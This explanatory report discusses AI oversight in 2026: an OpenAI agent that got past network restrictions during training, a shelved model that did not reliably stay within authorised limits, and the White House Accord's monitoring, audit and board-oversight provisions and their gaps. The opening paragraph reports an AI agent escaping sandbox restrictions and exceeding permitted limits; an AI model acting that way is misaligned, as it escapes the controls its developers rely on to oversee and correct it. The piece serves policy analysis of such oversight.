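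In September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it was confident of better safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, Reuters reported.

These decisions are good evidence that companies will pause when their own systems alarm them. But the companies acted only after accidents, and they chose when to resume. Some rivals carried on, and Google announced its Gemini 4 model on 30 September. A company with a six-month lead would lose only a thirteenth of it by pausing for two weeks, but pausing for a year would put it six months behind a rival that kept working at the same speed.

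On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the controls, bring in outside auditors or evaluators, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. The Accord adds no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

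Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides no common auditor or testing method. Companies could therefore pass different tests and all claim success. Illinois will at least require that auditors have no financial interest in the companies they audit and that developers publish a summary of the results. No Chinese developer signed the Accord, so it gives American companies no assurance about their foreign rivals.

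The Accord also relies on company boards to correct managers, which may be difficult. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 during a scandal, as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him eleven days later, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Both chief executives had supporters powerful enough to bring them back, though neither dispute was about whether to pause a dangerous model.
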